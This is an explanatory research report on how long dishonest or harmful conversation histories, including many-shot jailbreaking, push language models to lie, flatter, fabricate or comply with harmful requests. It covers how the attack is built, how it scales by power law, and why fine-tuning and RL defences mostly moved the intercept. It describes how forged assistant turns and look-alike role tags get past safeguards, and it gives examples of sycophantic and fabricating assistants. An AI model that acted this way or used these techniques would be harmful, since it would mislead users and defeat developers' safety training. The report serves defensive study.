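# Training language models to stay honest after long dishonest conversation histories

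## What is a dishonest context prefix, and how does it affect a model?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which their developers train to answer honestly, among other things. A model that tells the truth in a fresh conversation may still start to lie when the assistant's earlier replies in the same conversation were lies. A model's context prefix is everything it reads before it writes its next turn, including the earlier conversation. A dishonest context prefix, or dishonest history, is one whose assistant turns contain lies, flattery or fabrications, whoever wrote them. Developers have tried to keep models honest after such histories by training the models further and by checking or changing the text before a model reads it.

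### A conversation as one text

A chat model receives the whole conversation as a single string. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the code that builds this string, called the chat template. The template joins all the messages into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and marks each message with a role tag: system for the developer's instructions, user for the person, and assistant for the model's replies. It then adds an opening assistant tag, and the model continues from there. Model families write these tags in entirely different ways, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents, but the principle is the same, and nothing in the string records who actually wrote an assistant turn.

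A model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed during a conversation, but the model can still pick up a pattern from the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model shown three product descriptions in a house style will write the fourth in that style. A question-and-answer pair that demonstrates a behaviour is called a shot, and a model can pick up bad behaviour from shots too. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack in which the prompt contains an invented dialogue where an assistant readily answers dangerous questions, followed by the question the attacker wants answered. The model still refuses after a handful of shots but tends to answer after a very large number (the company tested up to 256).

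In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues found that a model's resistance to this attack falls along a power law as demonstrations accumulate, and that in-context learning on harmless tasks follows the same kind of curve. They take the similarity as some evidence that the two share a mechanism, which is a reasonable reading but far from proof. If they are right, the ability that lets a model copy a house style also lets it copy dishonest answers, and honesty training would have to weaken the second use without harming the first. Longer conversations make this harder because demonstrations accumulate with every turn while the model's weights stay fixed.

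### Lying, flattery and fabrication

In a lying history, a used-car dealer's chatbot might have the repair records in its prompt but give a buyer false answers about past accidents, the mileage and the brakes. In a flattering history, a student might submit several weak essays and the assistant calls each of them ready for publication, though it would list serious faults if a stranger asked about the same essay. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user against one's own better judgement. In a fabricating history, a lawyer might ask for precedents and the assistant invents case names, dates and quotations. When the buyer then asks about the airbags, the student wants a frank opinion, or the lawyer asks whether the cases exist, an honest reply breaks with the assistant's earlier behaviour, and in the lawyer's case has to retract its earlier answers.

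Dishonesty is different from inaccuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the receiver to accept it as true, and inaccuracy as holding a false belief. To tell the two apart, they give a model a prompt that creates pressure to lie, and separately ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms. A second model extracts the claim from each answer, and software compares the claims. If the model gives one answer to the neutral questions and a different one under pressure, it has lied, whether or not its neutral answer was correct.

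Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (-0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the individual scores are old, but the correlations are a reason not to treat factual skill as evidence of honesty. One of the benchmark's six kinds of pressure prompt, "Doubling Down", comes close to a very short dishonest history. These prompts test whether a model sticks to a falsehood that it generated earlier, according to the summary in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025).

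A long dishonest history makes it harder to tell a lie from a mistake. Ren and colleagues deliberately left out prompts that claim new evidence, because such prompts may change what the model believes. Thirty assistant turns that all assert a false date could also change its belief. If the model repeats the date in its next turn, it may be lying, or it may have come to believe the date because of the context. Counting wrong answers cannot distinguish these cases, so an experimenter also has to find out what the model believes with the history in place.

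### How a model comes to have such a history

The most direct way to create a dishonest context prefix is through a programming interface. *Using the Messages API*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, explains that the interface does not carry a conversation over between requests by default, so the developer sends the whole history each time. Earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", and developers may write them themselves. They can use this to show the model what a good reply looks like, but they can also insert forty turns of lies.

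People who use a chat app cannot write the assistant's turns. Anil and colleagues point out that ChatGPT and Claude.ai offer no way to insert an invented dialogue as history. Users can still paste a transcript into a message, where it sits between user tags. These tags protect the model less than one might expect. Experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) indicate that models infer who is speaking from the style of a passage, even where the tags are missing or wrong. Companies can strip genuine role tags from user input, which is called input sanitization, but attackers can respond with look-alike tags. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) includes such imitations in both its training data and its tests.

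A dishonest context prefix often arises without anyone planting it. In a long session, the model may flatter the user in its fifth reply or invent a figure in its ninth. Because every later request includes the full conversation, that reply stays in the model's context for each new turn.

A less obvious case starts with a role-play. A developer instructs the model to play a con artist, for a game or a test, and later deletes the instruction but keeps the assistant turns. Without the instruction to show that the lies were fiction, those turns look like the way this assistant normally talks.

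### Terms for turns and for training

Researchers call an assistant turn on-policy if the model would itself produce it, such as its own slip in a long session, and off-policy if it comes from outside, such as a turn from a stranger's transcript. Prefill is assistant-side text that someone else wrote and placed in the model's own turns. Anthropic's documentation uses the word only for an assistant message at the very end of a request, which the model is to complete. Claude models after the 4.5 generation reject such messages with an error, though they still accept invented turns earlier in the conversation. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word for any text in the transcript that the model did not generate, which is the useful sense for dishonest histories.

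Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a model to reproduce example responses token by token. Reinforcement learning (RL) is further training that rewards or penalises the model's own responses. Lambert stresses that RL scores whole responses and can also teach a model what to avoid, whereas SFT only gives it text to imitate.

Loss masking determines which turns of a training conversation the model learns to reproduce. The model still reads the masked turns as context. Lambert lists two common choices for conversations of several turns, which are to train only on the final assistant turn or to mask the user's turns and train on every assistant turn. The choice matters much more for a dishonest history than for ordinary data, because the second option would train the model to produce the lies. The usual remedy is to mask the bad turns and train on a recovery turn, which is an honest or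 otherwise proper assistant turn that follows the bad history.

### Do earlier turns carry over into later answers?

The attack that Anil and colleagues studied uses invented turns chosen to be bad. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's own behaviour persists from turn to turn when the conversation has not been manipulated. They tested three open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on six sets of questions. They counted wrong answers, which they call hallucinations, on two trivia sets and refusals on two sets of harmful requests. The other two sets tested sycophancy. In one, the user claims expertise and asserts a wrong answer. In the other, the user offers the right answer but says they are usually wrong, and a sycophantic model fails to confirm it.

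For each model and question set, they ran 100 conversations of 20 turns. Each conversation began with one model answer of the required kind, and the model then continued from its own growing conversation history. They ordered the questions so that consecutive ones were on similar topics. They labelled the answers by string matching, which was wrong in 6.5% of the 900 cases they checked by hand.

They then treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends on the present one. There are two states: the behaviour is present in a turn (+) or absent (−). The measure of persistence is the sum of the two probabilities of staying put, which is the trace of the chain's transition matrix:

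Tr = P(+ | +) + P(− | −)

Since P(− | −) equals 1 − P(+ | −), the trace minus one is P(+ | +) − P(+ | −), the difference between how often the behaviour occurs after a turn that shows it and after a turn that doesn't. A trace of 1 means that the previous turn doesn't help predict the next. The table gives the averages for the three models, with two control conditions in the last columns.

| Questions | Behaviour | Rate after a turn with it | Rate after a turn without it | Trace | Trace, topics shuffled | Trace, question held fixed (Llama only) |
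|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | wrong answer | 0.74 | 0.62 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| TriviaQA | wrong answer | 0.44 | 0.32 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| SORRY-Bench | refusal | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Do-Not-Answer | refusal | 0.89 | 0.30 | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| User right but unsure | sycophancy | 0.55 | 0.23 | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| User wrong but confident | sycophancy | 0.25 | 0.11 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

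The main result is an average trace of 1.31, but part of this may come from the similarity of neighbouring questions rather than from the history. Hard questions tended to follow hard ones, and requests that any model would refuse tended to follow each other, which alone pushes the trace above 1. Shuffling the questions lowers the average to 1.06. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carryover depends on a coherent topic, but one would also expect this drop if similar questions had produced much of the persistence.

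The last column compares answers to the same questions after a turn with the behaviour and after a turn without it. In this comparison, the effect almost disappears for wrong answers and shrinks a great deal for refusal. It holds up best for sycophancy, at 1.20 and 1.13, although these figures come from Llama alone while the main column averages three models. So an earlier flattering answer does seem to make the next one likelier, by roughly 13 to 20 percentage points, but the evidence that one wrong trivia answer leads to another is weak. Two commercial models showed a similar pattern in the uncontrolled measure. When the user was right but unsure, GPT-5 reached 1.23 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.40; when the user was wrong but confident, they reached 1.05 and 0.99.

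Simhi and colleagues also examined the internal activations of the three open models. They averaged the activations at the first token of each answer, separately for turns with and without the behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was widest for refusal (34 to 67 degrees), narrower for sycophancy (15 to 28) and narrowest for wrong answers (6 to 14), and it correlated with the trace (rank correlation 0.78). They call this a geometric trap, but acknowledge that a correlation does not establish a cause. In their control with shuffled topics, the angles stayed about the same while the persistence largely disappeared, so a wide angle cannot be enough to make a behaviour persist.

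The study also has limits as evidence about dishonest histories. Its wrong answers can only be counted as inaccurate, because nobody checked what the models believed, and its refusals are usually the behaviour developers want. Only the sycophancy sets come close to dishonesty. The previous turn mattered far more than those two or three turns back, so the experiment cannot show how the history's influence grows over a hundred turns.

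Most research on much longer histories measures behaviors other than lying. Anil and colleagues measured how models answered harmful requests and yes/no questions about malign personality traits, and whether they insulted the user. Their "deception" category contains harmful requests about deception, and a model can comply with one without lying to its user. Most experiments that train models to resist bad histories also measure harmful answers and insults, and far fewer test whether a model lies to its user.

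## How is the effect of prefix length measured?

An experimenter can measure the effect of prefix length by filling the prefix with bad assistant turns, asking a final question, and recording how the answer changes as the number of turns grows. The obvious measure is how often the model answers badly. Anil and colleagues also recorded the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a bad answer, which measures how probable that answer was, and fitted a formula to the results. Most arguments about whether training protects a model against long histories are about the numbers in that formula. Anil and colleagues measured harmful answers, insults and malign personality traits, but not lying to the user.

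### Building the prompts and scoring the answers

Anil and colleagues got their bad answers from a "helpful-only" model, which its developers had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. It wrote about 2,500 harmful questions in each of four categories, along with answers that comply. It also wrote insulting replies to 568 harmless questions that people had asked. A third, existing collection contains yes/no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy. The experimenters shuffled the question-and-answer pairs, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and added a new question at the end. In most experiments that question came from the same collection as the examples, so the model being tested only had to continue the pattern.

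They scored the result in two ways. First, they let the model answer and prompted Claude 2.0 (Anthropic's main model in 2023) to classify whether it had refused. This classifier agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 answers.

In the second, the model writes nothing. The experimenter takes a bad answer that already exists, places it after the final question, and reads off how probable the model finds it. The NLL is

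NLL = average of −log P(a* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q*)

where q₁ to qₙ are the example questions, a₁ to aₙ are the bad answers to them, q* is the final question and a* is the bad answer to it. The average runs over many final questions and many draws of the examples. An NLL of 0 means that the model is certain to give the bad answer, and a high NLL means that it is very unlikely to. Most answers are several tokens long, so the experimenters add up the NLLs of the tokens.

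One pass over a long prompt measures the effect of many prefix lengths, because a language model predicts each token from the text before it. In a prompt of 100 question-answer pairs, the model's predictions for the second answer show the effect of one earlier pair, and those for the hundredth show the effect of 99. Anil and colleagues built their prompts from overlapping stretches of one list so they could test short and long histories on mostly the same questions. This reduces noise but introduces some bias.

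### What probabilities show that samples miss

Suppose that a model gives a bad yes/no answer with a probability of 3 in 10,000 after one shot and 2 in 100 after four. The bad answer has become more than fifty times as likely, and its NLL has fallen from about 8 to about 4. An experimenter who samples twenty answers in each case will probably see no bad answers and conclude that nothing has changed.

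The sampled results for Claude 2.0 show the same difficulty. The table gives the rounded percentage of harmful answers that Anil and colleagues found for each category of harmful request and number of shots.

| Category | 1 shot | 8 shots | 16 shots | 32 shots | 64 shots | 128 shots | 205 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent or hateful | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 29 | 39 |
| Deception | 0.4 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 37 | 51 | 73 |
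| Discrimination | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 33 | 64 | 68 |
| Regulated goods | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 12 | 31 | 40 | 57 |

The first row shows no effect from sixteen violent examples, but the NLL for the same requests falls smoothly from the first few shots. The drop in NLL is therefore early evidence of a failure that sampling would only reveal at 32 shots or more.

The NLL can hide a failure on some questions because it is an average of logarithms. If the NLL is 0.1 on one question and 7.9 on another, the average is 4, which looks fairly safe. Yet the model gives the bad answer to the first question about 90% of the time.

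Answer length causes a bigger problem. For harmful requests, whose answers run to a paragraph or more, Anil and colleagues plotted NLLs between roughly 400 and 560. At 64 shots, Claude 2.0 was answering about a third of the deception requests, but the NLL was still in the hundreds. A model that is entirely willing to help can phrase its answer in a huge number of ways, so the probability of any one wording is tiny. The level of the NLL is therefore a poor measure for long answers, and only its change with the number of shots is informative. An absolute threshold makes sense for answers of a word or so.

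*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* avoids part of this problem by averaging the NLL over an answer's tokens instead of summing it. It estimates that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct begins to fail at an average NLL of about 1.0 on one of its sets of harmful questions. A 200-token answer with that average would have a summed NLL of 200, so figures from the two studies can't be compared directly.

### The power law

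Anil and colleagues found that the NLL falls with the number of shots n according to

NLL = C n^(−α) + K

C, called the intercept, sets the height of the curve at its start. The exponent α, called the slope, determines how fast resistance falls as shots accumulate. K, the offset, is a floor that the NLL approaches but never reaches. After one shot the NLL is C + K.

The shape is easiest to see on log-log axes, where each step to the right multiplies the number of shots by a fixed factor and each step down divides the NLL by a fixed factor. If K = 0, taking logarithms of both sides gives

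log NLL = log C − α log n

which is a straight line that falls with slope α. Raising C moves the whole line up, and lowering α makes it flatter. If K is above zero, the line starts out falling and then bends until it is nearly level just above K.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the three parameters matter. Suppose the bad answer is a single word and the model counts as having failed once the NLL falls to 1, a probability of about 37%.

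| Shots | C = 8, α = 0.5, K = 0 | C = 16, α = 0.5, K = 0 | C = 8, α = 0.25, K = 0 | C = 8, α = 0.5, K = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 64 | **1** | 2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 256 | 0.5 | **1** | 2 | 2 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.75 |
| 4,096 | 0.125 | 0.25 | **1** | 1.625 |

With C = 8 and α = 0.5, the model fails at 64 shots. Doubling C delays the failure to 256 shots, and halving α instead delays it to 4,096. With K = 1.5, the NLL stays above 1 however long the history is.

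For K = 0 the failure point follows from the formula. Setting the NLL equal to a threshold t gives C n^(−α) = t, so n^α = C/t, and therefore

n = (C/t)^(1/α)

At a threshold of 1, halving α squares the number of shots the model can withstand. Doubling C multiplies that number by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5 and 16 when α is 0.25. Raising the intercept therefore helps much more when the slope is already shallow. If K lies between zero and the threshold, the model fails at n = (C/(t − K))^(1/α). For example, an offset of 0.5 moves the failure in the first column from 64 shots to 256.

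An attacker with a longer context window can overcome any increase in C as long as α stays above zero and K stays below the threshold. Developers who want protection at every length have to bring α close to zero or raise K, as Anil and colleagues also conclude. Even then, the protection depends on the final value of K. In the last column the NLL settles near 1.5, where the model still gives the bad answer about 22% of the time, so "never fails" means only that the NLL never crosses the threshold the experimenter chose. For long answers, a positive K is even weaker evidence of resistance, because part of it may reflect the many possible wordings.

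It can also be hard to tell a high K from a low α. On log-log axes the steepness of the curve at n shots is

α × C n^(−α) / (C n^(−α) + K)

For the last column this is 0.42 at one shot, 0.2 at 64 shots and about 0.04 at 4,096, although α is 0.5 throughout. A straight line fitted to the later points would give an α close to zero. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* fits straight lines and reports their slope and intercept, without a separate K, so a flatter line in that study could come from a change in either α or K. Either change would protect the model over the lengths tested.

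### How far to trust the formula

The power law describes the data well, but why it holds is still unsettled. Anil and colleagues offer a simplified model in which one attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier text) averages one signal from each shot. As shots accumulate, the average settles and the attack's expected success rate approaches its limit as a power law with exponent 1. They left testing whether real models work this way to future work.

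The formula also breaks down at very short histories, since n^(−α) is infinite when n is zero. Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as a measure of how the model behaves with no examples at all, but strictly speaking the formula has no value there. In an appendix they propose a bounded version,

NLL = C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

where n_c is a further constant that they fit to the data. With no shots this gives C + K, and for large n it behaves like the original. It fits the psychopathy questions well even at small n, though they concede that the extra parameter might be the only reason.

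Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive another formula by treating the model as a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior belief about which task it faces and updates that belief with each example. On GPT-2 models (small models from 2019), their formula was as accurate as the existing ones. They also trained models to suppress a behaviour, tried to bring it back with many examples in the prompt, and report that their formula predicted when it would return.

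The choice of formula makes little difference within the measured range, but it matters for extrapolation. A claim that a model will stay honest through 4,096 shots, based on tests with at most 256, relies on the curve keeping its shape over a sixteenfold increase in length.

### What Anil and colleagues found

On Claude 2.0, the attack did not work at all with 5 shots and worked consistently, though not every time, with 256. The tasks ranged from insulting the user to giving violent or deceitful content. At 205 shots, between 39% and 73% of the answers to harmful requests were harmful, and the rate was still rising at the longest prompts, of nearly 70,000 tokens. Insults were easier to elicit. More than half of the replies were insulting after about 8 shots, and more than 90% after 256.

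The comparison of models from different developers used the personality questions. Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B all adopted the malign answers after around 128 shots, and the rate of malign answers approached 100% with enough shots. Their NLL curves became straight lines on log-log axes. Yes/no questions probably make this an easy case, because a model can copy a pattern of one-word answers without having to generate a method for doing anything harmful.

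A separate part of the team reran the attack on Claude 2.0 with its own code and HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests, while the best other attack HarmBench's developers had tried on this model succeeded on 2%. The attack also worked after some changes of topic and format.

Anil and colleagues compared several sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family and found that larger models were often more vulnerable, needing fewer shots to reach a given probability of success. On many tasks the larger models also had a higher α, meaning they learned faster from the context. If the same held for dishonest histories, making a model larger would not reliably make it more stable in long conversations.

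Whether model size changes α seems to depend on the task. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues fitted a version of the formula to results from an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A single exponent worked for all sizes, and size affected only the term that replaces K. The larger models did better at every length but did not gain more from each added shot. That version of the formula did not hold for the psychopathy questions.

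Anil and colleagues also tested the base model for Claude 2.0 on harmless tasks, using six sets of questions about logic, trivia and common sense, with correct answers as the examples. The NLL of the correct answer again fell as a power law in the number of examples.

The models and most of the data behind these results are private, and the published curves have no error bars because the experimenters chose to cover many datasets rather than measure a few precisely. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* found the power law again on an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 48 shots and 100 final questions per dataset. One of its two authors, Nina Panickssery, also worked on the original study.

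### The "deception" category does not measure lying

Claude 2.0's 73% deception rate after 205 turns measures how often the model helped with requests to deceive other people, not how often it lied itself. Anil and colleagues generated these requests from AI companies' acceptable use rules, which forbid things such as disinformation campaigns, fake reviews and pyramid schemes. One example asks how to spread conspiracy theories about a public health crisis on several social networks, and the bad answer gives instructions.

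A model can follow such a request without telling its user anything false, and a model that refuses every such request could still lie to a customer about a car's mileage. The insults are not lies either. The personality questions are a little closer to a test of honesty, because a model that claims malign traits may be misdescribing itself, but Anil and colleagues did not check what the models believed.

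The method would also work for lying. An experimenter could fill the prefix with false answers to questions that the model gets right in a fresh conversation, then measure the NLL of a false answer to a new question. A fall in the NLL would show that the history makes the false answer more likely. The experimenter would still need a separate test of the model's beliefs to tell a lie from a mistake. Short answers, such as dates or yes/no replies, would avoid the problem of wording.

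### Curves for newer models

Anil and colleagues (2024) tested models from 2023, several generations behind those of 2026. Anthropic said at the time that it had already put some protections in place, and developers have changed their training since then, so the shot counts in the paper are a poor guide to current models.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of shots from 32 to 256 and measured how often the attack produced harmful answers. The success rate rose with length to 10.7% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3 (2024). These rates are much lower than Claude 2.0's, but the studies used different requests and classifiers, so the gap does not measure progress. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate peaked at 63.5% with 64 shots.

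The shot counts in this study need some caution because its main table and text don't match. The table lists the 63.5% for Llama as a 32-shot result, while the text gives it as a 64-shot result. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, another open model, have a similar mismatch.

Chen and colleagues also looked for the effect of length inside two open models. They recorded activations at the last token of a fixed harmful request and compared them with activations for ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. As the number of shots rose from 1 to 16, the activations moved step by step from the harmful region to the harmless one. This shift could serve as another measure of how strongly a history influences the model, and like the NLL it captures gradual change. Chen and colleagues interpret the shift as a temporary form of training on the harmful examples. However, their derivation assumes that the examples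 are a small disturbance, which becomes harder to defend as the history grows.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that jailbreak success on models that process both images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, rises steadily with the number of harmful demonstrations.

All of these behavioural results are success rates. There appears to be no published NLL curve, and so no estimate of C, α and K, for a leading commercial model of 2025 or 2026. One obstacle is that outside researchers need the probability of each token, which many commercial interfaces do not provide. Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google's models for this reason. Without those probabilities, a rate of 10.7% at 256 shots could reflect a high intercept, a shallow slope or a floor. With a high intercept, the success rate would eventually become high as the history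 grew to thousands of turns, whereas a high enough floor would keep it low.

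## Why did the first training attempts move only the intercept?

An obvious way to protect a model against a bad history is to train it on such histories, with a good answer at the end of each. Anil and colleagues tried this in 2024 with SFT and RL, and also tracked the effects of ordinary training. In every experiment the intercept rose, so the model withstood more shots before it failed, but the slope and the offset barely moved. The experiments measured insults and harmful answers, but not whether the model lied to its user.

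### Ordinary training

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant with SFT and then RL on a broad mix of dialogues. Anil and colleagues tested the model at several points during each stage and plotted the NLL of bad answers against the number of shots. They tracked insults through both stages, and requests for help with deceiving people through RL. Training moved the curves up, but each added shot still lowered the NLL at about the same rate as before. One caption in the paper describes the intercept as falling, but the text and the curves show it rising.

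A higher NLL after RL could be an artefact of temperature. RL is known to shift a model's effective temperature, which is how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. If RL concentrates probability on a few wordings, an insult that someone else wrote becomes less likely even if the model is just as willing to insult. To check this, the team recomputed Claude 2.0's NLLs for insults at six temperatures between 0.7 and 1.9. The best setting, 1.3, lowered the curve by much less than RL had raised it, so temperature is not the main cause of the rise.

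### Training on the attack itself

For the targeted SFT experiment, Anil and colleagues built conversations of 1 to 10 shots. The example questions, example answers and final question could each be harmless or harmful, which makes eight combinations. The final answer was always harmless, so it was a recovery turn whenever the example answers were harmful. The researchers included conversations with harmless examples so that the model would keep its ability to use a long context.

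The harmless answers came from existing collections of helpful and harmless dialogue, and the "helpful-only" model wrote the harmful ones. Training used about a billion tokens. The team then tested prompts of 1 to 30 shots, including harmful answers to both harmful and harmless questions.

With more training, the model became less likely to give a harmful answer when the prompt contained few or no harmful examples, but the slope stayed about the same. If the model had learned to ignore harmful examples in short prompts, the curve should at least have flattened over the lengths used in training, which the tests included. A failure to extrapolate from 10 shots to 30 therefore can't be the full explanation.

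For targeted RL, the team took the usual mix of training prompts and replaced the harmlessness part with many-shot prompts of up to 10 shots. A preference model (a model trained to score replies) penalised harmful replies. Anil and colleagues describe the trained model as a snapshot of Claude Instant, a smaller sibling of Claude 2.0, taken before RL in their April 2024 preprint, and as a smaller Claude 2.0 instance in the later conference version. The intercept rose again and the slope did not change. Raising the share of many-shot prompts to as much as half of the mix made no qualitative difference.

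The RL result probably overstates the gain somewhat. The NLL of the harmless test answers also rose during RL, and the team suspects the model's style had drifted from the wording of those answers. The same drift would raise the NLL of pre-written harmful answers even if the model had not become less willing to give harmful answers.

The formula suggests one reason why training on short prompts does so little to flatten the slope. Suppose that the bad answer is a single word and that C = 16, α = 0.5 and K = 0. After 10 shots the NLL is about 5.1, so the model gives the bad answer about 0.6% of the time. A flatter curve would hardly improve the training score on prompts of that length. But after 1,000 shots the same model gives the bad answer about 60% of the time. This explanation leaves open that training can flatten the slope, and *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reported a flatter one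 on an open model in 2025.

### Why harmless examples stopped mattering

The team also found that, before the targeted SFT, adding harmless examples made a harmless answer more likely. After enough training, the extra examples made no difference and the slope went to zero.

This looks like the result developers want for harmful examples, but the way training produced it wouldn't help there. An example in the prompt is useful to the extent that it contains information the model hasn't already learned. Training had taught the model what the harmless answers in this dataset look like, so further examples added almost nothing. In the formula, the part of the NLL that examples can remove, C n^(−α), had shrunk to near zero, so the curve could equally well be described as having a C near zero.

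The curve for harmful answers could become flat in the same way only if the model learned to produce harmful answers without any examples. In a safe model, the curve must be flat while the NLL is still high, so harmful examples in the context must not make harmful answers more likely. The control shows that SFT can remove the effect of examples that agree with the training target, which is much easier to learn.

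### Copying from the context

If the attack shares a mechanism with ordinary in-context learning, that mechanism would also set the slope. Its best-known part is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier place in the text resembling the current one and copies what came next. Given "banana→yellow, grass→green, sky→", these heads help the model continue the pattern.

In the simplified model of Anil and colleagues, where one head averages a signal from each shot, the exponent of 1 comes from a short calculation. Let v be the average signal over all possible examples, s² the variance of the signals and hₙ the average over the n examples in the prompt. If f(h) is the probability of a bad answer given signal h, then for a single number h,

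f(hₙ) ≈ f(v) + f′(v)(hₙ − v) + ½ f″(v)(hₙ − v)²

Over many prompts the middle term averages to zero, because hₙ is above v roughly as often as below it. The average of (hₙ − v)² is s²/n, so the expected probability is f(v) plus a constant divided by n. The paper gives a second reason for the same exponent. The head also puts some attention on the marker at the start of the text, and that share shrinks roughly as 1/n as examples accumulate.

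This would explain why training doesn't change the slope. The exponent comes from the arithmetic of averaging, while training can change f, which is how the rest of the model uses the signal. Results with different formats fit this explanation. When the team swapped the user and assistant tags, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", the height of the insult curve changed substantially but its slope did not. The four categories of harmful request also had similar slopes despite their different content.

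But the simplified model conflicts with two other findings. It predicts an exponent of 1 for every model, whereas Anil and colleagues measured larger exponents in larger models on many tasks. It also predicts that the NLL settles at −log f(v) after many shots. That limit is the offset K, so training that changes f should usually change K, but the team saw no significant change in K during SFT or RL. Bad examples may still work through ordinary in-context learning, but this version of the idea doesn't explain the training results.

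### Bayesian updating

A different explanation treats the conversation as evidence about what kind of speaker the assistant is. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. Let w be the weight of the ill-behaved component before the conversation starts. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of that component by a likelihood ratio for each sentence, which is how much more probable the sentence is under the ill-behaved component than under the other. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

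log-odds after n sentences = log(w / (1 − w)) + βn

Here β is the average evidence in one sentence. Training lowers the starting point by making w smaller, but if it leaves β unchanged, each bad sentence still shifts the model by the same amount. The model switches to the bad behaviour after about n = log(1/w)/β sentences, so however small w is, a long enough prompt will still cause the switch unless training removes the bad behaviour altogether.

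Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B chat, using text from a copy they had fine-tuned to be disagreeable. They estimated log(1/w)/β at 3, and the model's behaviour did shift after roughly that many sentences. They measured agreeableness and, in an appendix, anti-immigration statements, but not lying. The fine-tuned copy is also only a stand-in for a component that nobody can extract from the model.

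The account loosely matches the training results, because it separates a starting point that training can move from a rate that training may not move, but it doesn't match the measured power law. If the ill-behaved component always gives the bad answer and the other never does, the NLL is log(1 + e^(L − βn)), where L is the log-odds against the ill-behaved component at the start. On linear axes, this falls in a nearly straight line and then decays exponentially towards zero, whereas a power law falls fastest at the start and then ever more slowly. The table compares the two curves using invented numbers.

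| Shots | Power law, C = 8, α = 0.5 | Bayesian, L = 8, β = 0.25 | Bayesian, L = 16, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7.75 | 15.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| 16 | 2 | 4.02 | 12 |
| 32 | 1.41 | 0.69 | 8 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.69 |
| 128 | 0.71 | about 0 | about 0 |

Better training delays failure by different amounts in the two models. In the Bayesian columns, doubling L moves the point of even odds from 32 shots to 64. In the power law, doubling C quadruples the number of shots before failure, according to the failure-point formula.

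The Bayesian account can still hold if later examples count for less. In the power-law column, the second shot moves the log-odds by 2.3 and the sixteenth by less than 0.1. Repetitive examples might well work like this, since a fifteenth insult adds little information to the first fourteen. Wolf and colleagues note that their proof still works if the evidence per sentence decays as a power law. But if the decay can be chosen freely, the account can fit many curves, so a good fit would be weak evidence for it. The simple version can predict success rates well. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* fitted log-odds that are linear in several features of the prompt and predicted held-out jailbreak rates to within about 3 percentage points on average.

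A further mismatch is that a smaller w should raise K in the power-law formula, whereas Anil and colleagues report a rise in C. While the bad answer is still unlikely, a smaller w adds the same amount to the NLL at every length. Their plots may not distinguish a rise in K from a rise in C, because the answers are long and the NLLs run to hundreds. For a curve that falls from 300 to 250, roughly the range of the plots for harmful questions, adding 30 gives 330 and 280, while multiplying by 1.1 gives 330 and 275. The paper shows curves for these experiments but doesn't list fitted parameters, so "only the intercept moved" is safer as a description of the plots than as a statement about C and K separately.

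Wolf and colleagues also found a hint that training can make matters worse. Their estimate of β was about five times larger for the model that had gone through RL than for the pretrained one. They conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also makes each bad sentence stronger evidence of a badly behaved assistant, since a well-trained one would almost never write it. A fivefold change is hard to reconcile with Anil and colleagues' description of the slope as unaffected by targeted training, although α and β are different quantities and the models were different.

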